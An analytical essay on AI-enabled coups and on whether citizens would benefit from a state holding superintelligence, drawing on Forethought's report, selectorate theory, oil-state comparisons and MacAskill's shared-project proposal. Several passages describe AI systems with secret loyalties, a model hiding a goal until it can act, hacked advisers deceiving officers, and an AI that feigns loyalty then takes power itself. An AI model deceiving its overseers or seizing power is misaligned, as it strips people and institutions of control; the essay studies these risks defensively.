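Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors. All three require AI far more capable than today's, but a state that controlled a superintelligence would already have such AI.

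One way is through an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist. If machines do their jobs and obey only the leader, those checks disappear. A leader could ask for such machines without admitting to planning a coup, by saying that he is the lawful commander of the armed forces, that war is close and that there is no time to argue about exceptions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first if the two conflict.

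He also wouldn't need to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought cites an estimate by Todd (2025) that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $1 an hour, running 2,000 robots around the clock would cost about $17.5 million a year. Robots fit for combat would cost more, but a head of state would have little trouble paying for them.

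Another risk is that an AI system has a hidden loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve an institution but really serves someone else. Unlike a human spy, a disloyal AI could have thousands of copies at work in a government's ministries and army. Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects are the most likely to create hidden loyalties, though officials or foreign governments could also do so. Researchers have already shown that an AI can hide a goal until it has a chance to act on it. So far this kind of deception is basic and easy to discover, and Forethought thinks it would be very difficult today to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing.

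The remaining risk is that a few people get exclusive access to the most powerful AI. If everyone had a superintelligence to advise them, a president's opponents could see through his plans about as quickly as he made them. But there may be fewer leading AI projects as costs rise or governments merge them. Within a project, executives and officials could demand unrestricted access for themselves on security grounds. Once AI does the research, the project may no longer need the human researchers who would have noticed what their bosses were doing.

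A monopoly makes exclusive access much more likely, because secrecy helps preserve the lead. The other two dangers take longer to develop, since officials must first put AI into ministries and armies. If the monopoly lasted six months, a faction would probably have to rely on exclusive access, unless the armed forces had automated a good deal before the monopoly began.

### A president, a general and a chief executive

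A head of state starts with the most legal authority. In one of Forethought's scenarios, he puts all advanced AI under a new agency, citing national security, and keeps the agency's best system for himself. The system plans campaigns that win his party huge majorities. He uses AI to watch the public and to take selected opponents to court, then invokes emergency powers and dissolves the legislature.

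Much of this could be legal. Governments often have powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Most people have broken some minor rule, and a government with millions of AI lawyers could find every breach but prosecute only its critics. Because the president takes power gradually, officers and judges may never all have to decide on the same day whether to resist. Davidson considers executive coups a more realistic danger in mature democracies than military coups, even without AI, and cites Hungary as a recent example of a leader removing checks on his power.

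Military commanders already have the weapons, but they need to believe that the rest of the forces are with them. Forethought imagines an army that still relies on human soldiers but takes most of its strategic advice from one AI system. A few senior officers with access to the best hacking tools take control of that system and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Earlier plotters had to capture a radio station to create that impression, and listeners could tell who was speaking, whereas in this scenario other officers would get the message from an adviser they trusted.

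This plan could fail quite easily. Officers can still call one another, and a second adviser from a different supplier might contradict the first. The plotters would also command human soldiers, who could turn against them once they learned the truth.

A company's leaders begin without an army. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company automates its own research, replaces all its staff and builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive has the robots make weapons. But factories are hard to hide and take time to build, so a government with ordinary soldiers could occupy the company's data centres long before the company had an army, if officials recognised the danger.

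The director of a state project could avoid this problem because the state would deploy his machines. In another scenario, the United States merges its AI research into a single project in 2030. The director replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him, and the armed forces come to depend on systems that are also secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has robots surround the White House, without having had to build a private army or persuade any soldiers.

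These stories show that the steps fit together, but not how likely any of them is. Forethought's report doesn't estimate a probability for them.

### What a faction could do that a state might not

A faction that captured the leading state would also gain that state's chance to dominate other states. Forethought notes that a coup in the country with the best AI could eventually let the coup's leaders take control of the rest of the world.

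A small group that seized control of the superintelligence might be better placed to take over the world than the government it replaced. In a country where many people have power, companies want foreign customers, researchers want to publish and allies expect to share in the benefits. Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the world depends on somebody resisting these pressures, and a faction with obedient AI could do that without winning over companies or voters. It also wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing to attack a country that had done nothing wrong, or about an election that might bring in a president with different plans.

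But a coup could also waste the lead. If a faction with a six-month lead spent three months securing the capital, it would have only three months left to deal with its rivals. Engineers might flee abroad with what they knew. The Dutch government could stop ASML from servicing the machines that make the faction's chips. Rivals that had been unsure whether to sabotage a democracy's AI project would be much more willing to sabotage one run by a dictator.

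A patient faction could avoid most of these disadvantages by waiting until the state had disarmed its rivals and then seizing the state. Citizens might support the state's rise to dominance because they trusted their constitution, and a handful of people might then take control. But many coup leaders have wanted little more than to rule their own country, so a faction able to dominate the world might instead use its power to keep control at home.

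### Whether the AI would take power for itself

If a plotter replaces all his human supporters with AI, the AI will be the only thing keeping him in power. It could then remove him and rule by itself. A sensible plotter should foresee this danger, and it might deter him.

Forethought replies that a coup is a risk whether or not developers learn to make AI do what they want. If they do learn, they can make it serve one person instead of the public. If they fail without realising it, a plotter may trust a system that only pretends to be loyal, and the coup could succeed until the AI took power from him. Only obviously untrustworthy AI would be likely to deter him.

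This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the AI's unreliability would protect the state, because the old government falls in either case and only its replacement is uncertain. It is a less convincing reply to the view that unreliability would deter plotters. Suppose a plotter values his present position at 50, absolute power at 100 and being overthrown by his own AI at 0. Even if the coup itself were certain to succeed, he should go ahead only if he thought the chance of the AI turning on him was below 50%. A comfortable chief executive might well decline that gamble, while a president who expected to go to prison after the next election might take it.

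Assuming the superintelligence is controlled weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A system that reliably follows a constitution is controlled but not loyal to the plotter. He would have to change whom it obeys, probably in a hurry and with very few people to check the work, and that change could make a safe system unsafe.

### Safeguards and their weak points

Forethought's report proposes safeguards to restore the checks that human accomplices used to provide. The simplest are rules about lawful use. For example, government AI should not serve a party's interests, and no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Large groups of autonomous weapons might need orders from several officials, and a court could veto those orders.

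A rule of this kind works only as long as the people who could change it leave it in place. Davidson points out in the AXRP interview that under current American law it might be entirely legal to program military robots to follow the president's instructions. A legislature could change that law, but a president who had already filled the legislature with loyalists could easily keep it. Collecting several signatures also takes longer than collecting one, and generals would object to the delay in a war.

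AI that refuses unlawful orders would be the closest substitute for human soldiers who are reluctant to help seize power. It would work well against an order to arrest the entire supreme court, but much less well if the court and the president accused each other of breaking the constitution, because the AI would have to decide who was right. A plotter could also make a lot of progress without ordering anything illegal. And an army might lose a battle if its weapons sometimes refused a lawful order by mistake. Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule under which fully autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a revolt. An AI could apply that rule without settling a constitutional dispute, but the rule wouldn't stop unarmed robots from occupying a television station.

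Audits could look for hidden loyalties. Forethought wants independent auditors to have access to a model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code that produced it. It also wants security measures that apply to even the most senior executives. But an auditor may need AI nearly as good as the system being audited. During a monopoly, only the project has such AI, and that AI might have the same hidden loyalty.

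Buying military AI from several suppliers is meant to stop one disloyal supplier from giving a plotter the whole army. How well this works depends on what the loyal systems do. Davidson says that if 10% of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough to seize power.

| Suppliers | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that more than half are compromised |
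|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |

The plotter needs more than half the suppliers if loyal machines would resist a coup, but only one if they would stand aside. Adding suppliers makes the country much safer in the first case and less safe in the second. Some machines would therefore have to oppose a coup, not just refuse to take part. But a machine allowed to fight its own side whenever it detects a coup is also dangerous, because it could be mistaken.

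The calculation also assumes that the suppliers are independent. If all of them used the same superintelligence to design their products, they would count as one supplier, and a single flaw could let a hacker into every machine.

Sharing access widely would keep one group from having all the best AI, but Forethought would share some abilities more widely than others. It would offer strategic advice to employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments, even if not to the public. It would give hacking tools first to the people who defend important computer systems. It would limit access to weapons research and have several government bodies oversee it.

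Protecting the state from a faction conflicts most directly with keeping the state ahead when it means giving more people access to the superintelligence. Every additional person with access could leak the technology, and foreign governments with access to its strategic advice would already share part of the state's advantage. Forethought accepts that a single closely guarded project would be better at keeping secrets from China, but such a project would also be easier for an insider to capture. A state that did everything it could to make its monopoly last would therefore make a coup at home more likely to succeed.

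A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought still thinks they are worth having, partly because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. It also hopes that powerful people will agree to restrictions now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to stage a coup. And it argues that some protections are hard for one side to remove, since a government can't change the terms on which it buys AI on its own. The American government tested that last argument in 2026.

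### Who commands frontier AI in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

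On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic's executives that he had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF".

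According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a supply chain risk is a supplier that the government may exclude from defence contracts because its products could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Department of War had relied on two different laws.

The courts disagreed. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, but said the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department under the other law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the department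 "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but said a supplier could be a risk without a bad motive.

The California court had found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its terms technically or see how the department used Claude. This is consistent with the fear described in the Washington ruling, because a company without access to a model after delivery can still train the next version to refuse certain orders. But the Washington ruling is a problem for anyone who wants AI to refuse unlawful orders, because the department can apparently exclude a supplier for fear of such refusals, at least when the department considers the orders lawful.

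On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

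The government's side has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports Trump's agenda, says that the military faces uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. The same point can be made on democratic grounds. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that can veto military operations is itself a small group with power over the state's AI. But if "lawful use" is the only limit, the department initially decides what is lawful. A limit that Congress wrote and the courts enforced would address both concerns better than a private contract.

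The two restrictions were a weak barrier to a coup, because anyone willing to overthrow the constitution would also be willing to break a supplier's terms of service. But the dispute shows how one safeguard can undermine another. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one company to betray the state, but it also lets the state replace a company that insists on conditions. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's objections because he could buy from its competitors. If Anthropic had controlled the only superintelligence, the government would have had more reason either to give way or to take over the company.

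The White House took a friendlier approach to the industry in September. On the 29th, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" in the title refers to present-day AI. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

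According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will monitor their models, have an internal team test whether the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and make a committee of independent board members responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. The accord is voluntary, and it doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

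An independent board committee could restrain a chief executive who wanted to misuse his company's AI, and outside evaluators might find a hidden loyalty if they had enough access. But the accord is mainly about models that do things their makers didn't intend, such as hacking, whereas a coup would use a model that followed its instructions. None of the four layers limits what the president may tell the government's purchased AI to do, and none gives Congress or the courts a part in supervising it.

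## Whether the state and its citizens would benefit if nobody staged a coup

Suppose that no faction ever captures the superintelligence. Elections take place on time, the courts stay open, and the system obeys the officials with legal authority over it. The state as an institution would prosper, with little to fear from foreign armies and probably more revenue than any government in history. But a state can prosper even if its citizens don't. The Soviet Union became a superpower under Stalin while millions of its people died in famines and labour camps.

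### Three kinds of benefit

Citizens could gain the power to change who governs or what the government does. They could also receive some of the new wealth as wages, dividends, public services or cash, and gain protection against the government imprisoning them, taking their property or killing them whenever it likes.

Many people have only one or two of these. A foreigner who works legally in Sweden can earn a good income and rely on the courts but can't vote in national elections. An Omani citizen gets free health care from the sultan's government but can't vote the sultan out.

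An unchanged constitution would protect some of these benefits better than others. Citizens would keep their votes and, at least formally, their say in government. Few constitutions guarantee an income, so the new wealth would go first to whoever owned the AI, which might be the state or a company's shareholders. Everyone else's share would depend on taxes and public spending. Citizens' security would depend on whether the machines that policed them followed court orders.

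Citizens' say in government could shrink even without any change in the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, have them draft the laws, and then ask them what the laws mean. Citizens would still choose the politicians, but the politicians would decide less and less.

### Why modern states serve their people

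The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European states became more responsive to their populations largely because rulers needed money and soldiers for their wars. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for 11 years, but in 1640 he had to recall it because he needed taxes to fight the Scots. Parliament used the opportunity to demand limits on his power. In 1918, after four years of total war, Britain gave the vote to all adult men and to most women over 30.

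Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to modern states. Governments need educated workers to compete economically, so they build schools. They also need people to staff the army, the police and the tax office, and those people can refuse orders. Even tax collection depends mostly on people paying voluntarily. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested heavily in education, which Kulveit and colleagues count among the reasons both countries became democracies about two generations later.

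Being needed gives people rights only if they can withhold what the ruler needs, which usually means being able to organise. Stalin needed workers and soldiers as much as any ruler did, but this didn't give them rights. A state with a superintelligence could eventually do without its people's work, and could also use surveillance to stop them organising.

The state couldn't do either during a six-month monopoly, when nearly all of its workers, soldiers and taxpayers would still be human. Citizens would therefore have some time to bargain.

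### How many supporters a leader needs

Selectorate theory describes more exactly whom a leader has to please. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) describe every political system with two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, the people who have some say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a country that elects its president directly, S is roughly all the adults and W is half of S. In a dictatorship, W may be a few thousand officers and officials.

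A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash, contracts and well-paid jobs, which go only to them. He can also provide public goods, such as clean air and honest courts, which benefit everybody. Private goods must be divided among the supporters, so the more supporters he has, the less each one gets. A leader with many supporters can therefore keep them happy more cheaply with public goods.

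Automation could change a dictator's choices. Suppose he has $1 billion a year to spend and needs the support of 10,000 people. If he divided all the money among them, each would get $100,000. A public hospital would cost $10 million and be worth $5,000 to each person in the capital, including all his supporters. They would want him to build it, because each would lose only $1,000 in payments.

Now machines replace the army, the police and the ministries, and the dictator needs only the ten people who keep the machines running. He still has $1 billion, and the hospital still costs $10 million and is worth $5,000 to each person. But the cost is now split among ten supporters, so each would lose $1 million. All ten would rather have the money, so the dictator doesn't build the hospital. In general, supporters want a project only if it is worth more to each of them than its cost divided by W,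 the number of supporters.

The size of S affects how loyal supporters are. If a supporter defects to a challenger who then wins, the new leader may drop him in favour of someone he likes better. In the model, the defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is W/S. If S is a million, that chance falls from 1% when W is 10,000 to 0.001% when W is ten. The ten supporters would have so much to lose by defecting that the dictator could keep more of the money for himself.

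That assumes the dictator could replace them with almost anyone. If only 12 people in the country knew how to run the machines, W/S would be 10/12, or 83%, and a defector could be fairly confident of keeping his job. The dictator would have to treat the engineers well, at least until the AI could maintain itself.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise warns that obedient AI could free dictators from the supporters who can now abandon them.

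Arena and Nicoletti dispute the theory's central prediction, that leaders with large coalitions will provide public goods. They argue that the theory's core assumptions don't clearly imply this, and that such leaders may prefer "club goods", which a group shares but outsiders can't use. The dictator with 10,000 supporters might build a hospital for officers and their families. If so, the public would lose less when he automated the army, because it was getting less to begin with.

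W, the size of the winning coalition, is also hard to measure. Two decades after the original model, *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced a measure built from a large dataset on political institutions and tested it against eight common measures of regime type. Governments with small coalitions also don't always neglect the public. China since 1978 and Vietnam since 1986 have combined one-party rule with very fast growth and large falls in poverty. But both governments needed productive workers, so they are poor evidence about a government that doesn't need them.

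In a democracy, automation wouldn't reduce W by itself. As long as the loser of an election has to leave office, a president needs the support of about half the voters, however many robots the government owns. Today, soldiers, police and officials who accept the result would make a defeated president leave. If machines replaced them, W would stay large only if the machines obeyed whoever lawfully held the office, rather than whoever held it when the machines were installed.

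### When the state no longer needs its people

Some writers call the loss of this incentive the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have worse governments and poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest. A government funded by oil doesn't need to educate people in order to tax them later. AI could have the same effect on a larger scale, because it could keep improving while oil runs out, and it could replace the drillers, soldiers and tax collectors that an oil state still needs.

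Automation may affect government budgets quite early. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) points out that governments tax labour at a higher rate than capital, so automation can widen a deficit by moving income from workers to owners. Suppose workers earn 60% of national income and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners earn 40% and pay 15%. The government collects 24% of national income. If the workers' share falls to 20% and tax rates stay the same, the government collects only 18%, and the economy has to grow by a third to keep revenue where it was. The government could tax the AI companies more, but it would then depend on those companies instead of its workers.

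A government that gets most of its revenue from AI also loses less by silencing people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* describes "coordination goods", such as a free press and the freedom to assemble. People use them to do business as well as to organise protests, so suppressing these goods also damages the economy. If a government collected $60 billion a year from people's earnings, and banning meetings and messaging apps cut those earnings by 5%, the ban would cost it $3 billion. If AI provided $54 billion of that revenue and people only $6 billion, the same ban would cost $300 million.

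Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect leaders with small winning coalitions and easy revenue to respond to a threat of revolution by restricting these freedoms. Leaders with large coalitions usually do better by giving the public more.

Kulveit and colleagues call the wider process "gradual disempowerment". It can happen without a plot, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Companies replace workers because AI is cheaper, and governments replace officials because AI is faster. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, but together they steadily reduce people's influence over the economy, the culture and the state. In the milder version, people stay rich in absolute terms but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the more severe version, they struggle to afford even necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

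Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand power to AI partly because countries that keep people in charge would fall behind their rivals. This pressure would weaken if a single state already dominated the world, because that state would have no serious rivals. It could keep human judges, even if they were slower than AI, and legislators who read bills themselves. But its leaders would have to want this, because nobody would force them to be efficient or democratic.

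Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual disempowerment is unlikely to go as smoothly as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. In their scenario, feedback loops only make matters worse and nobody fights back effectively. But Jedlička argues that people react to what they expect. Customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, workers who expected AI to make them powerless might strike, vote for new parties or attack data centres years before it happened.

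This is a strong objection to the gradual version, because gradual change gives people time to notice. It is weaker if the state gets a superintelligence suddenly and in secret. And if the protesters win only cash payments, they will depend on the state for their income without gaining any power over it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could give the state economic leverage over its citizens in this way.

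*Position* (2026) therefore recommends that governments tax tokens before they lose their reason to care about citizens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process. An early tax would create a habit of sharing and an administration to carry it out, but a later government could repeal the tax if people had no power to stop it.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

*Position* supports its case by claiming that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong, since both are fairly rich countries that give their citizens free health care and education. Oil states treat their people in very different ways.

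| Country | Say over decisions | Share of the income | Security from abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Free elections | Large | Strong |
| Oman | Very little | Large for citizens | Partial, since the state can jail its critics |
| Equatorial Guinea | Almost none | Very small for most people | Weak |

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of a little over $8,000 a year per person, and each had one ruler for the whole period. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109.

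The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion, and he built roads, clinics and schools partly to win people over. Rulers who face no serious threat from below can keep the money for a small circle. If this is right, Oman is a discouraging precedent for a state with a superintelligence, because a government with machine police would have little reason to fear a rebellion.

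Norway is more encouraging. It found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. It has saved much of the money in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already quite democratic did not. This suggests that the United States, with its long-established elections and courts, should have a good chance of staying democratic. But we shouldn't be too confident, because Venezuela was a democracy with oil for decades before it became authoritarian.

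Even with its oil wealth, Norway has always needed its people. Oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue, and Norwegians still do the work, pay high taxes and serve in the army. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can survive a windfall, but it isn't evidence about whether a democracy would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens' labor, taxes or military service.

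### Whether wealth would make generosity cheap

Leaders might still look after their citizens because it would cost them so little, which is also why a dominant state might share its wealth abroad. Giving every American $50,000 a year would cost about $17 trillion, more than half of the country's present output. If output grew a hundredfold, the same payments would take less than 0.6% of it.

The arithmetic is right, although $50,000 would buy less land than it does today, since the supply of land can't grow a hundredfold. But people don't always give what they could easily afford. In 2024, rich donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in official aid, less than half of the 0.7% target that the United Nations adopted in 1970. Retired people in those countries receive far more. In the United States, Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support the elderly, account for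 about a third of federal spending.

Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in the army, so in Tilly's terms the state hardly needs them. But they can vote, and younger voters have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Poor people abroad can't vote in the countries that could help them. This comparison suggests that people without economic leverage can keep a large share of the income as long as they keep an effective say in government, and that foreigners should expect much less than citizens.

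Alaska shows how a share can depend on a political decision. Since 1982 the state has paid each resident a yearly dividend from the earnings of its oil fund. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that he had the power to do so. Alaskans could at least respond by voting for candidates who promised to restore the money, and many did.

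A government can also be generous to some of the people it rules and not to others. Qatar provides very well for its citizens, but nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners who have no claim on those benefits. If a state ruled the world, most people might be excluded in the same way.

### A shared project

One way to keep a wide public in charge is for several countries to own the superintelligence together. In a note for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the danger of the first AGI project becoming a world government strengthens the case for a jointly owned project, though he doesn't claim that this would be the best design overall.

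He thinks governments should lead the project, because companies design their boards to protect shareholders and have never had to govern a population. He also expects a government to hastily take over any private project that came close to success. He wants several governments to share control so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

The members would be democracies. MacAskill doubts that the United States would give up enough power to let every country vote. He also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. He argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters brings most of the gain in moral diversity, because it multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million. Extending the vote to the whole world would multiply that number by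 only about 80.

Each member would have a fixed number of votes. If votes followed population, a country could take control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. MacAskill acknowledges that fixed votes would also become unfair over time. If a country's population grew tenfold, each citizen would have a tenth of their original influence.

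The hardest part would be choosing the initial voting weights. In a group made up of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, America would have about a third of the votes if they were weighted by population, so it could be outvoted. Weighting by economic output would give it about half, enough to block any decision. If India joined and the weights followed population, India would have about 58% of the votes. The founders would probably refuse that, so the weights would reflect bargaining power more than any principle.

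Votes would matter only if the system obeyed them. If all the data centres were in Texas and American engineers held the credentials, the American government would control the system in practice, whatever the terms of the treaty. The partners would need a physical way to stop the system, such as cryptographic keys that several governments had to use together.

MacAskill also wants the arrangement to expire after a set number of years, so that the members can design something better with the AI's help. His model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded on interim terms in 1964. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped each member's share at 40%. So a leading country has accepted a smaller role when a temporary arrangement ended. But America needed its partners to build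 ground stations and buy the service, and its satellites gave it no power to overrule them. Temporary powers can also last a long time when their holders decide whether to renew them, as in Egypt, where rulers kept one state of emergency in force for 31 years.

Countries outside the project would get no vote. MacAskill proposes giving them major benefits and credible assurances that the members will respect their sovereignty, partly to deter them from attacking the project. These assurances would be as hard to believe as an American promise to China, because nobody could enforce them once the project was dominant. If China, Nigeria and Indonesia stayed outside, close to two billion people would receive benefits only as long as the members chose to provide them.

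### A charter built into the AI

The designers could build the public's rights into the AI itself instead of trusting the members. This would address Tilly's problem, because the AI would pay citizens and respect their rights as its charter required, even if they had nothing to bargain with.

A charter could cover all three kinds of benefit by requiring the AI to take orders only from whoever won the last election, to obey the courts when it used force, and to divide 1% of national output equally among citizens. If the American economy grew to a hundred times its present size, that 1% would come to about $88,000 a year for each person.

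A government that wanted to spend less on people could evade the rules by creating ten digital citizens for every human one, which would cut each payment to about $8,000. It could also take away its opponents' citizenship. A careful charter would forbid both, but its drafters would have to anticipate every such trick or let someone interpret the rules later.

Somebody would also have to be able to amend the charter, since no author can foresee everything. Whoever could amend it would ultimately rule, like a board that can rewrite its AI's constitution. In 2010 Hungary's Fidesz party won about 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in parliament. That was enough to change the constitution, so the party wrote a new one without needing the opposition's support.

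A higher threshold for amendments would make it harder for a majority to abolish a minority's rights. If an amendment needed the consent of 90% of voters in two elections ten years apart, no ordinary majority could do it. But a minority of 11% could then keep a bad rule in place for centuries, and a superintelligence would enforce it far more thoroughly than any human court. The best compromise is probably to make basic rights very hard to change and everything else fairly easy, though people would still disagree about which rights are basic.

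### One ruler or many

The public might lose control even without a coup, and writers on AI disagree about the least bad alternative. Some would rather have a single person or a small group control an obedient superintelligence than give one to everybody. They argue that if everybody had one, someone would eventually use it to design a plague or seize power.

Some people also think that a completely secure ruler might be fairly kind. Past tyrants had rivals to fear and limited wealth to fight over. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have neither problem, and most people wish others more good than harm. They accept that a sadist might become the ruler, and one of them guesses there is a 1% to 10% chance of this.

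Opponents reply that rulers have usually treated people worse when those people had less power over them. Leopold II governed tolerably well in Belgium, where a parliament limited his power. In the same years he owned the Congo outright, and his agents killed and mutilated people to make them collect rubber. A ruler with robots wouldn't need forced labour, but the United States didn't need the labour of most Native Americans either, and it drove them off their land because settlers wanted it. Opponents also expect the ruler to choose an AI that flatters him, so he might never learn that he was wrong.

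The opponents have the better evidence, because nobody has ever had the security that is supposed to make a ruler kind. But their case against a lone ruler doesn't prove that everyone should have a superintelligence. They hope that other people's AI would detect and stop each new weapon, and one that nobody could stop in time would prove them wrong. Most people on both sides would rather avoid building an obedient superintelligence.

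A small group would probably be safer than one person. If each member had a 5% chance of being cruel, and these chances were independent, there would be only about a 0.1% chance that a majority of a five-person committee was cruel. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because the same ambition or ideology might bring all five to power. One member might also get rid of the others.

The outcome would also depend on how the controllers made decisions, even if they meant well. A committee could require unanimous consent and never get it, or leave a difficult question to voters or experts who hadn't had time to understand it. It could also settle a question too soon. For example, if someone offered humanity ten billion years of happiness on earth in return for never using the resources of space, most governments would probably accept at once. Later generations might consider it a terrible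 bargain, since almost all the energy and matter within reach is beyond earth.

One answer is to agree first on how to make decisions, and to postpone permanent choices until people have had time to think. MacAskill's expiry date would serve this purpose, and the founders could enforce it with a charter that instructs the AI to stop obeying the project's board on that date. They would still have to specify what the AI should do if the members couldn't agree on a new arrangement. If the old arrangement continued by default, any member that liked it could keep it in place by refusing every alternative.
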